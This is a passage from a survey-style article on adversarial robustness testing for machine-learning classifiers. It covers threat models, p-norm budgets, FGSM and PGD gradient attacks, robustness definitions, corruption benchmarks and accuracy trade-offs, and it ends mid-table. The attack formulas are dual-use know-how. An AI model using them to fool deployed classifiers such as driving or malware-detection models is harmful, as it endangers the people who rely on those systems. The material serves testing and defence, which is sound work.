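# Adversarial robustness as a testing goal for machine learning models

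## What is an adversarial input, and when does a model pass a test against it?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. An adversarial input (called an "adversarial example" in many papers) is an input crafted to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. A natural input is the kind a model meets in ordinary use. In the usual illustration, an image-recognition model correctly identifies a panda in a picture, then misidentifies it after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see.

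Most of the theory concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network used as a classifier computes one number per class and returns the class with the largest number (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*). Developers train the model on labelled examples and keep back a separate set, the test data, to check how it behaves. The model's accuracy is the share of the test data it classifies correctly.

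A tester needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether the output for a given input is right. For ordinary test data, the oracle is the label a person has attached. Such labels are expensive, and new inputs don't have them yet. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, treats this as a particularly bad case of a problem software testers already knew, because people build learning systems to answer questions whose answers nobody has written down. Adversarial testers partly avoid the problem by starting from a seed, an original input with a known label that the model handles correctly, and changing it so little that the label should still hold.

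### Where the idea came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy on handwritten digits to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy on them was still 51%. A fair number of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely different examples.

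*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cites research on attacking learning systems going back to 2004. Later work showed that an attacker could defeat an otherwise excellent network with very small changes to its input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simple arithmetic explanation. If a model adds up n weighted inputs, with weights of average size m, then moving each input by ε in the worst direction changes the total by εmn. With thousands of pixels, the total changes a lot even though no single input moves by more than ε.

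Software testers began working on the subject in 2017. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) argued that the standard practice of gathering and hand-labelling test data misses rare cases. Their tool ran several models built for the same task on the same altered input and treated disagreement as a sign of error, so the models served as oracles for one another. In one case, a driving model correctly steered left on an image of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. Pei and colleagues considered adversarial inputs useful but narrow, because the change must stay tiny or a person has to relabel the result.

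By 2019, researchers had adapted several software-testing methods to neural networks. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) lists differential testing (comparing the outputs of similar programs, as DeepXplore does) and mutation testing among them. *RobOT* (2021) describes testing research that, in turn, uses security researchers' attacks to generate test cases. The basic definition of an adversarial example has hardly changed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines it as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

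### The threat model

A claim that a model is robust can be tested only against a threat model, which states the assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker with no limits will always succeed, for instance by flipping bits in the stored weights or changing a picture until it really does show something else. The US standards agency NIST (2025) likewise organises its taxonomy of attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

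An attacker's goal may be untargeted or targeted. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses C(x′) for the class the model returns on the changed input and y for the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds when C(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only when C(x′) is a specific class the attacker chose in advance. Which errors matter depends on the use. The makers of a malware detector may worry a lot about malicious programs being classified as harmless and very little about harmless programs being classified as malicious.

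A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker has access only to its inputs and outputs. A black-box attacker may see the probability of every class or only the predicted class, and may have a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except small secrets, like the key in a cryptographic system. They argue that a model that withstands white-box attacks will also withstand black-box attacks, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

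An attacker with only black-box access can also craft inputs against their own model and try them on the target, relying on the carry-over between networks that Szegedy and colleagues had observed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images and viewed them through a classification app on a phone. The app recognised the clean picture of a washer but misclassified the altered versions, which had been made without using the app's own model.

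The capability part of the threat model specifies what the attacker can change. For images, this is usually a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change to the seed that the test allows. Such a budget does not suit every field. For example, an attacker may change a malicious program a great deal, as long as it still does its damage.

The threat model also limits which attacks can refute a claim of robustness. If developers claim that their model resists changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, then in Carlini and colleagues' view only an attack within that limit refutes the claim. A successful attack of another kind may still show that the model is of little practical use, but the developers never claimed that the model would resist it.

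### Measuring the size of a change

A budget needs a unit. The common choice is a p-norm, for which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the formula

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where v is the difference between the changed input and the seed. Testers mostly use p = 2 and two special cases, 0 and infinity, that have simple definitions of their own. Take a seed with three numbers, (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), and a changed version, (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). The difference is (0.3, 0, −0.4).

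| Norm | What it measures | Value for (0.3, 0, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | how many of the numbers changed | 2 |
| 2 | ordinary straight-line distance | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| ∞ | the largest change to any one number | 0.4 |

The norm determines what kind of attacker the test represents. Under the 0 norm, the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount, because this norm ignores the size of each change (*Feature Squeezing*, 2017). Under the infinity norm, the attacker may change every pixel slightly. The 2 norm can stay small when many pixels each change slightly. Carlini and Wagner note that none of these norms is a perfect measure of what looks similar to a person.

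### Gradient attacks

Within a given budget there are far too many possible changes to try them all. With white-box access a tester can calculate a promising one. During training, a loss function J measures how wrong the model's output is for an input x with true label y, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to push the loss up. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ, gives for each number in the input the direction in which to move it. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step in that direction:

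x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative. Every number with a non-zero gradient therefore moves up or down by exactly ε, the most the infinity-norm limit allows. This takes one gradient calculation per seed. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, the method produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

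The single step treats the loss as though it rose in a straight line all the way to the edge of the budget, and for a deep network that is only roughly true. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps of size α and recalculated the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

Clip moves any value more than ε from the seed back to the limit and keeps pixel values in their legal range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the same scheme for a general set of allowed changes, start it from random points inside the budget, and call it projected gradient descent (PGD).

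Kurakin and colleagues compared the single-step and repeated attacks on 50,000 photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The single step halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Raising ε had little further effect until about 32, from which point the attack was effectively destroying the image's content. The repeated attack made finer changes and fooled the model more often for budgets below 48. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the repeated attack on several images from 100,000 random starts. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that there could be isolated points with higher loss that such attacks never reach.

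Neither formula is certain to fool the model, and researchers differ on whether an input that fails to do so should be called adversarial. Kurakin and colleagues apply the word to every image that their methods produce. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, reserve it for inputs that the network misclassifies. The first usage is handier for testing because testers need a name for the inputs before they know the results.

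### Local adversarial robustness

The definition of passing comes from Katz and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues adopt it in their survey. A model h is locally robust at an input x, for a budget ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, h(x′) = h(x)

In words, no change within the budget alters the prediction. The prediction does not have to be correct. A model that labels every picture "panda" is locally robust at every input, for any budget. A model that mislabels the seed also satisfies the definition if it gives the same wrong label to every nearby input.

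The oracle for a robustness test therefore needs two things that the definition leaves out. The first is a seed whose label y the tester trusts and which the model already classifies as y. The second is label preservation, meaning that the changed input still has the seed's true label. Given both, the tester can apply a mechanical rule: the model fails at that seed if any input within the budget gets a label other than y. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers do not require a correctly classified seed, and some count any change of prediction as a successful attack.

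The small budget limits the attacker, and it also means the tester doesn't have to label thousands of new inputs by hand.

For example, a linear model with two input features and weights (3, −1) computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ and outputs "yes" when the score is above zero and "no" otherwise. The seed (1, 2) has the true label "yes" and a score of 3 − 2 = 1. Under the infinity norm, the attacker may move each feature by up to ε. Lowering the first feature by ε takes 3ε off the score, and raising the second by ε takes off another ε, so the worst drop is 4ε. For any linear model, the worst drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues' single step finds it exactly.

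At ε = 0.2, the worst input is (0.8, 2.2), with a score of 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2, so the answer is still "yes" and the model passes. At ε = 0.3, the worst input is (0.7, 2.3), with a score of 2.1 − 2.3 = −0.2, so the model fails. The result changes from pass to fail at ε = 0.25, where the worst-case score reaches zero.

If a tester at ε = 0.3 draws changes to the same model's input at random from the allowed square, instead of calculating the worst one, only one draw in 54 breaks the model on average. If the budget of 0.3 refers to the 2 norm, the worst drop is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, and the model passes, so a budget is meaningless unless its norm is stated.

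Nobody can find a real network's worst case just by inspecting its weights. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a program by Katz and colleagues that either proves local robustness at a seed or produces an input that violates it. They applied it to a network of 300 internal units from a prototype of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, testing five seeds at five infinity-norm budgets between 0.01 and 0.1. The network was robust at three of the seeds for every budget. At the other two, it was robust at a budget of 0.025 but not at 0.05. For one seed, the proof took 6 seconds at the smallest budget and about four hours at the largest.

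Proofs of this kind do not scale to networks of industrial size, so most testers attack the model instead, searching for adversarial inputs. Finding one shows that the model fails at that seed, but a failed search leaves open whether a better attack would have found one.

### Global adversarial robustness

A local verdict covers one seed. To cover a whole region of inputs D at once, Katz and colleagues proposed a second definition, which compares scores in place of labels. With C(x, ℓ) for the score that the model gives label ℓ on input x, and τ for the tolerated difference in score, a model is globally robust if

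for all x, x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, and for every label ℓ, |C(x, ℓ) − C(x′, ℓ)| < τ

In other words, nearby inputs get similar scores. (Katz and colleagues write δ for the distance and ε for the tolerance, which are easy to mix up.) The definition has to compare scores rather than labels. Any model that changes its answer across a continuous region gives different labels to some inputs just on either side of the boundary, so it would fail a test that required all neighbours to share a label.

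A model that is globally robust in this sense can still fail a local test. The two-feature model's score moves by at most 4ε at any input, so at ε = 0.2 the model is globally robust for any tolerance above 0.8. But the input (1, 2.9) has a score of 0.1, and changing each feature by 0.2 can lower the score to −0.7, which turns the answer from "yes" to "no".

Published versions of the definition vary. Dong and colleagues include the absolute value. Zhang and colleagues omit it, which makes no difference because the condition covers each pair of inputs in both orders. They also use h for the predicted label in the local definition but subtract one h from another in the global one, which only makes sense if h now stands for a score. More fundamentally, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness. A property that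 covers every possible input also covers many of no practical interest, and the version in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) explicitly includes meaningless noise.

The global property is also much harder to check, because the proof has to handle two copies of the network at once and neither input is fixed. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. Testers tend to run the local check on many seeds and summarise the results.

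### Reporting the result

Testers usually summarize the results in one of three ways. Robust accuracy is the share of seeds that the model classifies correctly and on which every attack in the test fails. Attack success rate is the share of attacked seeds, or of attempts, on which the attack achieves its aim. The smallest successful change is the shortest distance from the seed at which an attack works, and testers report its mean or median over the seeds.

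Robust accuracy and attack success rate are easy to confuse. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. One attack causes it to misclassify 20 of those 90, and a second causes it to misclassify 15. Eight images are in both groups, so the attacks succeed on 27 images in total. The model still classifies 63 of the 100 images correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is 63%. The success rates, measured over the 90 images, are 22% for the first attack, 17% for the second and 30% for the two together. If the tester also counts the 10 images that the model got wrong before any attack, the joint rate rises to 37% for the same model, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

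Both figures also depend on the threat model and on the strength of the attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box ones. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded against it on 100% of the images.

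Testers who measure the smallest successful change don't need to fix a budget beforehand. For the two-feature model, this change is 0.25 under the infinity norm and 1/√10, about 0.32, under the 2 norm. For a large network, testers report the smallest change that their attacks found, which is an upper bound on the true minimum. The CLEVER score, one of the measures that Dong and colleagues used, instead estimates a distance below which no adversarial input exists. Computing it doesn't require running an attack, but it is a statistical estimate, so it doesn't prove that a particular seed has no adversarial input within that distance.

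## How does adversarial testing fit beside accuracy and ordinary robustness tests?

A tester can run three kinds of test on the same model. An accuracy test checks how often the model is right on natural inputs. An ordinary robustness test uses inputs that are noisy, damaged, unusual or invalid, but not chosen to defeat the model. An adversarial test uses inputs that an attacker chose to defeat it.

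| | Accuracy test | Ordinary robustness test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | natural | noisy, damaged, unusual or invalid | crafted within a threat model |
| What determines the input | ordinary use | chance, the environment or a fixed list | an attacker looking for an error |
| Wanted behaviour | the right label | the right label, or a safe refusal | the right label |
| Usual summary | average over expected data | average over the listed disturbances | worst case for each seed |

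### The formulas

Zhang and colleagues define correctness as the probability that a model h gives an input x its true label c(x), where x comes from the distribution D of future data:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn from D

Nobody has the future data, so testers estimate E by the model's accuracy on the test data. Robustness compares the correctness of a system S with that of δ(S), the same system after some disturbance:

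r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

If a model is right on 90% of clean images and 72% of blurred ones, r is 0.18 for that blur. A larger r means a less robust system, despite the name, and a model that guesses at random has a perfect r of zero. The definition also covers more than most tests do, because δ may disturb the training data, the learning program or the software framework as well as the input.

Both terms of r are averages. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the average case beside the worst case. With f for the model, y for the true label and b for a small budget, they write:

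corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of Pr[f(c(x)) = y]

adversarial robustness = minimum over changes δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < b of Pr[f(x + δ) = y]

Taken literally, the adversarial formula defines a single change that does the most harm when added to every input. Most attacks instead choose a separate change for each input. The quantity that matches these attacks is the probability that there is no input within the budget of x that the model gets wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) define it this way in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

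Following software engineering convention, Zhang and colleagues class correctness as a functional requirement and robustness as a non-functional one, along with efficiency, fairness and interpretability. This distinction is hard to maintain for adversarial tests, because each failure is a wrong label and so also a failure of correctness. Zhang and colleagues accept that these properties can share root causes, but want testers to treat them separately because they show up in different ways.

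Security is a further property, which they define as resilience against harm from people who manipulate or illegally access parts of the system. Low robustness is one cause of insecurity. A model is easier to attack if small changes to its inputs cause errors, and easier to poison if small changes to its training data do. But a model could pass every robustness test and still be insecure, for instance because someone can steal a copy of it.

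### Invalid inputs and valid-looking ones

The survey follows a glossary by the IEEE, an engineering association, in defining robustness as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". An early example of testing for this is the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University, which first used the term "robustness testing". It tested the programming interfaces of operating systems and crashed some of the systems completely.

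Adversarial robustness does not fit this definition well. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sub-category of robustness, but they also say that the changes are "designed to be hard to detect", so an adversarial input is usually meant to look valid. This affects the test oracle, which determines whether a response passes. An error message is a good response when a program expects a number and receives a word, but a driving model that receives a stop sign with a few altered pixels should still answer "stop sign", and a refusal to answer is also a failure, or at least a drawback. Researchers dispute whether generated inputs are valid, but a tester has to decide which response counts as a pass before running either kind of test.

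### Random noise and chosen noise

A linear model shows how much a test result can depend on whether the noise is random or chosen by an attacker. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 features by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and answers "yes" when the total is above zero. One starting input has a total of 1, and the test allows each feature to change by up to 0.02.

An attacker moves each feature in the direction that lowers the total. Each move lowers it by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0. The total falls from 1 to −1 and the answer changes. Any change above 0.01 per feature would have been enough.

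If a coin toss instead decides whether each feature moves up or down by 0.02, most of the effects cancel out, and the total moves with a standard deviation of only 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. Changing the answer would take a move of 50 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sums of independent random terms, puts the chance of that below one in 10⁵⁴². A tester using random noise would almost certainly never see a failure, even though the random change and the chosen one are the same size under every norm.

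The effect of a chosen change grows in proportion to the number of features, while the effect of a typical random change grows with the square root of that number. With 10,000 features, a chosen change therefore has 100 times the effect of a typical random one. With two features the difference is small, which is why random changes occasionally broke the two-feature model in the previous section.

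Random noise can also change the larger model's answer, but it has to be much stronger. If the noise in each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the total also has standard deviation s. The answer changes in one draw out of 100 when s is about 0.43, which is 43 times the change per feature that the attacker needs.

### Corruption benchmarks

Ordinary robustness tests for images usually apply a fixed list of disturbances. The best-known list is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 types of corruption to its validation images: several kinds of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on these corruptions,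 since the benchmark tests how a model handles new ones. For the same reason, they supply four extra types for tuning.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so raw error rates are difficult to combine. For each corruption type, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much corruption increases the model's error compared with AlexNet's.

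Corruption error and relative corruption error can give very different impressions of the same network. Suppose corruption raises AlexNet's error from 40% to 80% and a newer network's error from 20% to 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80 = 75%, which looks like progress. Its relative corruption error is 40/40 = 100%, because corruption raised both networks' error by 40 percentage points.

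ResNet-50, a later design than AlexNet, did better on damaged images only because it did better on all images. It cut clean error from AlexNet's 43.5% to 23.9% and had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, but its relative score was 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. This pattern doesn't always hold. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, had a clean error of 21.0% and a relative score of 80.1%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which tests stability. It contains sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. The model's answer should stay the same throughout a sequence, so the tester can count how often it changes without needing labels. The network ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the frames differed slightly in scale.

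### Do the two kinds of robustness go together?

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained networks to handle either adversarial or common disturbances and tested them on the other kind. They used images of birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, with 10,000 images per class. They narrowed a list of 17 common disturbances to ten by dropping two that hardly affected the network and five that overlapped with others. The overlap was among noises and among blurs, where a network trained on one kind also coped with the others. Their score is the accuracy on disturbed images divided by the accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means no loss of accuracy.

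Training on all ten disturbances raised the average score from 0.85 to 0.97 but gave almost no protection against white-box attacks. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated attack described earlier, the network trained this way scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the standard network.

Laugros and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to the training data. A network trained on PGD inputs scored 0.42 under white-box PGD, but its average on the ten common disturbances was still 0.85. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

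Their scores for individual disturbances tell a more complicated story:

| Disturbance | Standard network | After training on PGD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shifted position | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

"Independent" seems too strong, because adversarial training had large effects on ordinary robustness that happened to cancel out in the average.

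Ford and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that adversarial inputs are just what one should expect from a model that sometimes errs in heavy noise. For a linear model the relationship is exact. If the model errs at a rate μ, below one half, in normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, then the Euclidean distance from the clean input to the nearest error is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

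where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is about −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. An image in the CIFAR-10 set consists of 3,072 numbers, and noise of that strength typically moves it a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. One mistake in 100 at a distance of 5.54 therefore implies a mistake more than 20 times closer. The 10,000-feature model obeys the same rule. Noise with s = 0.43 moves the input by about 43, and the nearest error is at a distance of 1.

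Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the rule holds for them. For several networks, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most test images, the distance was close to the linear prediction. They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any model and implies that at least half of the noisy versions of an image lie within the distance d of an error. Because this result applies to noisy images, it doesn't prove that the clean image has an adversarial input nearby.

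On the corruption benchmark, adversarial training improved the average score but greatly reduced accuracy on some corruptions. On the most severe contrast corruption, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the standard one. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits was an exception to the paper's general thesis, because it resisted small attacks without getting any better in noise.

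These findings conflict less than they appear to, since both teams saw gains on noise and blur and losses on contrast. Their averages differ at least partly because their lists of corruptions differ, so an average is hard to interpret without knowing what is on the list. Noises and blurs make up seven of the 15 types in ImageNet-C, but only two of the ten that Laugros and colleagues kept. If their list had included three noises and four blurs, as ImageNet-C does, and the additional ones had behaved like those they kept, the PGD-trained network would have averaged 0.88 and the standard network 0.83. The same experiment would then have looked like evidence that adversarial robustness and robustness to corruptions go together.

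Failing an ordinary robustness test can expose a weak adversarial defence, but passing one is much weaker evidence that a defence works. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a quick noise test would have pointed to their weakness. Researchers had also broken a defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing, yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a network fine-tuned with it changed its answers 41% less often on slightly disturbed images. The network that Laugros and colleagues trained on all ten disturbances did very well on them but had practically no resistance to white-box attacks.

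All of these results are averages over a test set. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, examine the robustness of single predictions. For example, an insurer whose model rejected a customer may want to show that small errors in the data wouldn't have changed the decision. They argue that the distance to the nearest adversarial input is the wrong measure for this, because random errors don't necessarily move an input toward the nearest decision boundary.

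Adversarial and ordinary robustness tests can rank two predictions differently. Suppose a model has one input, and its measurement error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Prediction A changes only if the input rises by more than 1. Prediction B changes if the input moves by more than 1.1 in either direction. B is more robust by the adversarial measure, because the smallest change that alters it is larger. But measurement error changes A about 16% of the time and B about 27% of the time.

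Scher and Trügler propose that testers model the errors likely to affect each input, draw many samples and count how often the prediction changes. The method works on black-box models, but it needs so many samples that it suits only inputs with few features, which rules out most images. It also depends on the tester's model of the errors, and that model may be wrong.

### The trade-off with accuracy

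Making a model adversarially robust can also lower its accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial classification problem in which the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the first classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06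 is too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, so the second classifier keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this problem. If p is the probability that the strong feature is right, and a classifier's accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then for budgets of 2η or more

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The strong feature indicates the wrong class for 5% of inputs, and a classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can follow it on at most a fifth of those. The classifier must therefore usually follow the weak features when the two conflict. The attacker creates the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs by shifting the weak features. The classifier then gets at most a fifth of these right, which is 19% of all inputs.

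Real data need not look like this. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are commonly assumed to be both accurate and robust on standard image sets, but that people score below machines on some of them. In their experiments on three image sets, adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there was little training data, most clearly on handwritten digits. With the full training sets it reduced accuracy, and training against stronger attackers reduced it more.

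*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet models and finds a similar pattern. Its fitted curve implies that the change needed to fool a model, measured by the infinity norm, shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. This comparison can't show that accuracy itself causes the weakness, because the models also differ in design.

Ford and colleagues consider this trade-off consistent with their own results, because adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images while raising it on noisy ones. A report on a hardened model should therefore give both its clean and robust accuracy.

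### Testing combinations of disturbances

The older benchmarks apply one disturbance at a time, but a car's camera may encounter fog, motion blur and low light together. Testing every combination of three disturbances with six levels each (counting "none" as a level) takes 6³ = 216 tests, and a fourth disturbance raises that to 1,296. Each test runs the model on a whole set of inputs.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs only some of these tests and predicts the rest. It runs the 91 of the 216 tests that involve at most two active disturbances. To predict the other 125, it fits a random forest, a predictor built from many decision trees, to the results of those 91. It uses a fitted predictor because disturbances often interact. If they acted independently, the accuracies could simply be multiplied, so a model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate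 disturbances would be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three.

TestifAI was tested on handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. Its reported aggregate error was below 7%, with 60–80% fewer runs of the model. The predictions were less reliable under the most severe disturbances. When all three disturbances were at level 3 or higher, the error in the average score reached 0.109 on one of the five tasks. That may be acceptable for a first survey of a model's weak spots, but it is large for a safety case. TestifAI also needs disturbances with meaningful levels of severity, so it doesn't apply to gradient attacks.

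Many severe combinations ruin the input so thoroughly that a failure is no surprise. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a related tool that searches for combinations that do a lot of harm while the input still resembles the original. The tool keeps a combination if no other does at least as well on both counts and better on one. It starts from random combinations, then repeatedly mixes and alters the best ones.

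To check the search, they ran all 1,296 combinations on each of four tasks: one with images, one with written questions and two with code generation. For images, 27 combinations met the standard, and only nine used a single disturbance. With a different measure of resemblance, 27 again met the standard, and four used a single disturbance. A benchmark that applies disturbances one at a time would have missed most of the combinations that met the standard.

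TESTNAV's search had mixed success. The eight comparisons covered four tasks, with two similarity measures for each. TESTNAV was fastest overall in three, including both for images, and simpler searches were fastest in the other five. At best, TESTNAV found the full set 2.15 times faster than other methods that also found all of it.

TESTNAV falls between ordinary and adversarial testing. It searches for conditions that make the model fail, as an adversarial test does, but it chooses among everyday disturbances and applies the same combination of disturbance levels to the whole test set. An attacker can tailor the change to each input, and the attack in the 10,000-feature example works only because of that tailoring.

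### A sensible order

Accuracy comes first because it is easy to measure and identifies the correctly handled inputs that an adversarial test needs as seeds. It is also the upper limit on a model's robust accuracy on the same inputs. It doesn't measure how the model handles inputs unlike the test data, such as foggy streets when the dataset contains only sunny ones.

Ordinary robustness tests come next, starting with single disturbances and then combining them. They need no attack and can expose problems that a small perturbation budget excludes, such as failures in low contrast. Poor accuracy under heavy random noise also suggests that adversarial inputs lie close to the clean ones. Testers should report how they prepared the images, because preparation can change the results. On one severe noise corruption, Ford and colleagues measured 57% accuracy when they added the noise directly, and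 10% when the same network saw the published JPEG files. These tests miss rare harmful perturbations that random noise would almost never produce.

Adversarial tests come last because they take the most computation. According to the Alan Turing Institute's undated guide *Adversarial Robustness Testing*, generating strong adversarial inputs often takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as running the model normally. A tester can put off that work while the model is still failing less demanding tests. This order only saves computation, so good results in the earlier tests are no reason to skip the adversarial test when someone has a motive to fool the model. Passing the adversarial test also doesn't show that the model can handle fog or a shifted camera, since such changes usually fall far outside the limits set for the attack.

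If developers then retrain the model to resist the attack, the tester has to repeat the accuracy and ordinary robustness tests as well as the adversarial one. Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images, and in Ford and colleagues' experiment it lowered accuracy under severe contrast changes by 30 percentage points, even though the network did better on the adversarial test.

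## What makes an adversarial input hard for people to notice?

Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as "designed to be hard to detect". This can mean that a person looking at the input doesn't notice the change, that a program screening inputs doesn't flag it, or that an ordinary test suite doesn't include inputs like it. If an attack paints a green lizard red, anyone can see the change, but few ordinary test sets would contain such a picture.

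Whether people notice an adversarial change depends on what the tester asks them to do. The tester can ask them to tell the changed input from the original when they see both, to say whether an input seen on its own looks altered, or to label it. People can see that a very grainy picture of a panda has been altered and still label it a panda, but they may take a 3 neatly redrawn as an 8 for a genuine 8. Studies with human viewers differ in which of these responses they measure, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

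### Distance as a substitute for viewers

Showing every test input to a panel of viewers is impractical, so researchers instead measure how much an input has been changed, most often with a p-norm. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes the norm as a surrogate for human perception in work on images, and as a more or less arbitrary limit on the attacker elsewhere. People don't judge network traffic data, for example, by whether it looks natural.

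A norm can replace a person's judgment of similarity only if every input that looks like the seed lies within the budget and every input within the budget looks like the seed. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that neither condition holds.

A simple picture shows why. Take a black image of 100 × 100 pixels with a white square, 50 pixels wide, in the middle. Black is 0 and white is 1. Three changes to this image have the same 2-norm:

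| Change | Pixels changed | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the square one pixel to the right | 100 | 10 | 1 |
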